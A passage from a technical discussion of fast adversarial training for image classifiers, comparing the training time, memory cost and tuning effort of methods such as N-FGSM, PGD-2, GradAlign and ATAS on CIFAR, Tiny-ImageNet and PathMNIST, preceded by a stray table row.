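| PGD checks | When to stop, repair or reset | Depends on how often they run | One saved set of weights for a rewind or reset | Threshold, frequency, strength of attack | Networks that also resist the checking attack |

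Small differences in the benchmark's training times mean little. LIET took 43 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 39 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number and size of images. RS-FGSM even finished slightly faster with the smooth-convergence penalty than without it.

On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 26% longer to train than PGD and was less robust than averaged PGD, so there was little reason to use it.

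Memory is a problem mainly for methods that store data for every image. Teymourian and colleagues could not fit ATAS on one graphics card for Tiny-ImageNet. Storing one perturbation per image should take only about 5 GB, so their implementation probably used memory for other things too. Keeping the perturbations in the computer's main memory would also free space on the card.

Tuning can take longer than any of these extra passes. In the benchmark, averaged PGD took about 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. Four full N-FGSM runs to find a good setting therefore take longer than one PGD run, which would probably be more robust. Teymourian and colleagues also argue that a method is no longer fast if it needs several runs to find its settings.

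N-FGSM's defaults are a reasonable first choice for CIFAR-like images because they worked in both comparisons and need no extra memory. If an AutoAttack check on a new dataset shows a collapse, the PathMNIST search suggests trying a shorter step before trying wider noise.

PGD-2 is another option for an unfamiliar dataset at the usual budget. With a fixed step of 4/255, it avoided collapse on all five datasets in the SORA table, including PathMNIST. It takes about 50% more computation than N-FGSM, so one PGD-2 run takes less time than two N-FGSM runs. This advice doesn't extend to larger budgets, where PGD-2 can collapse too.
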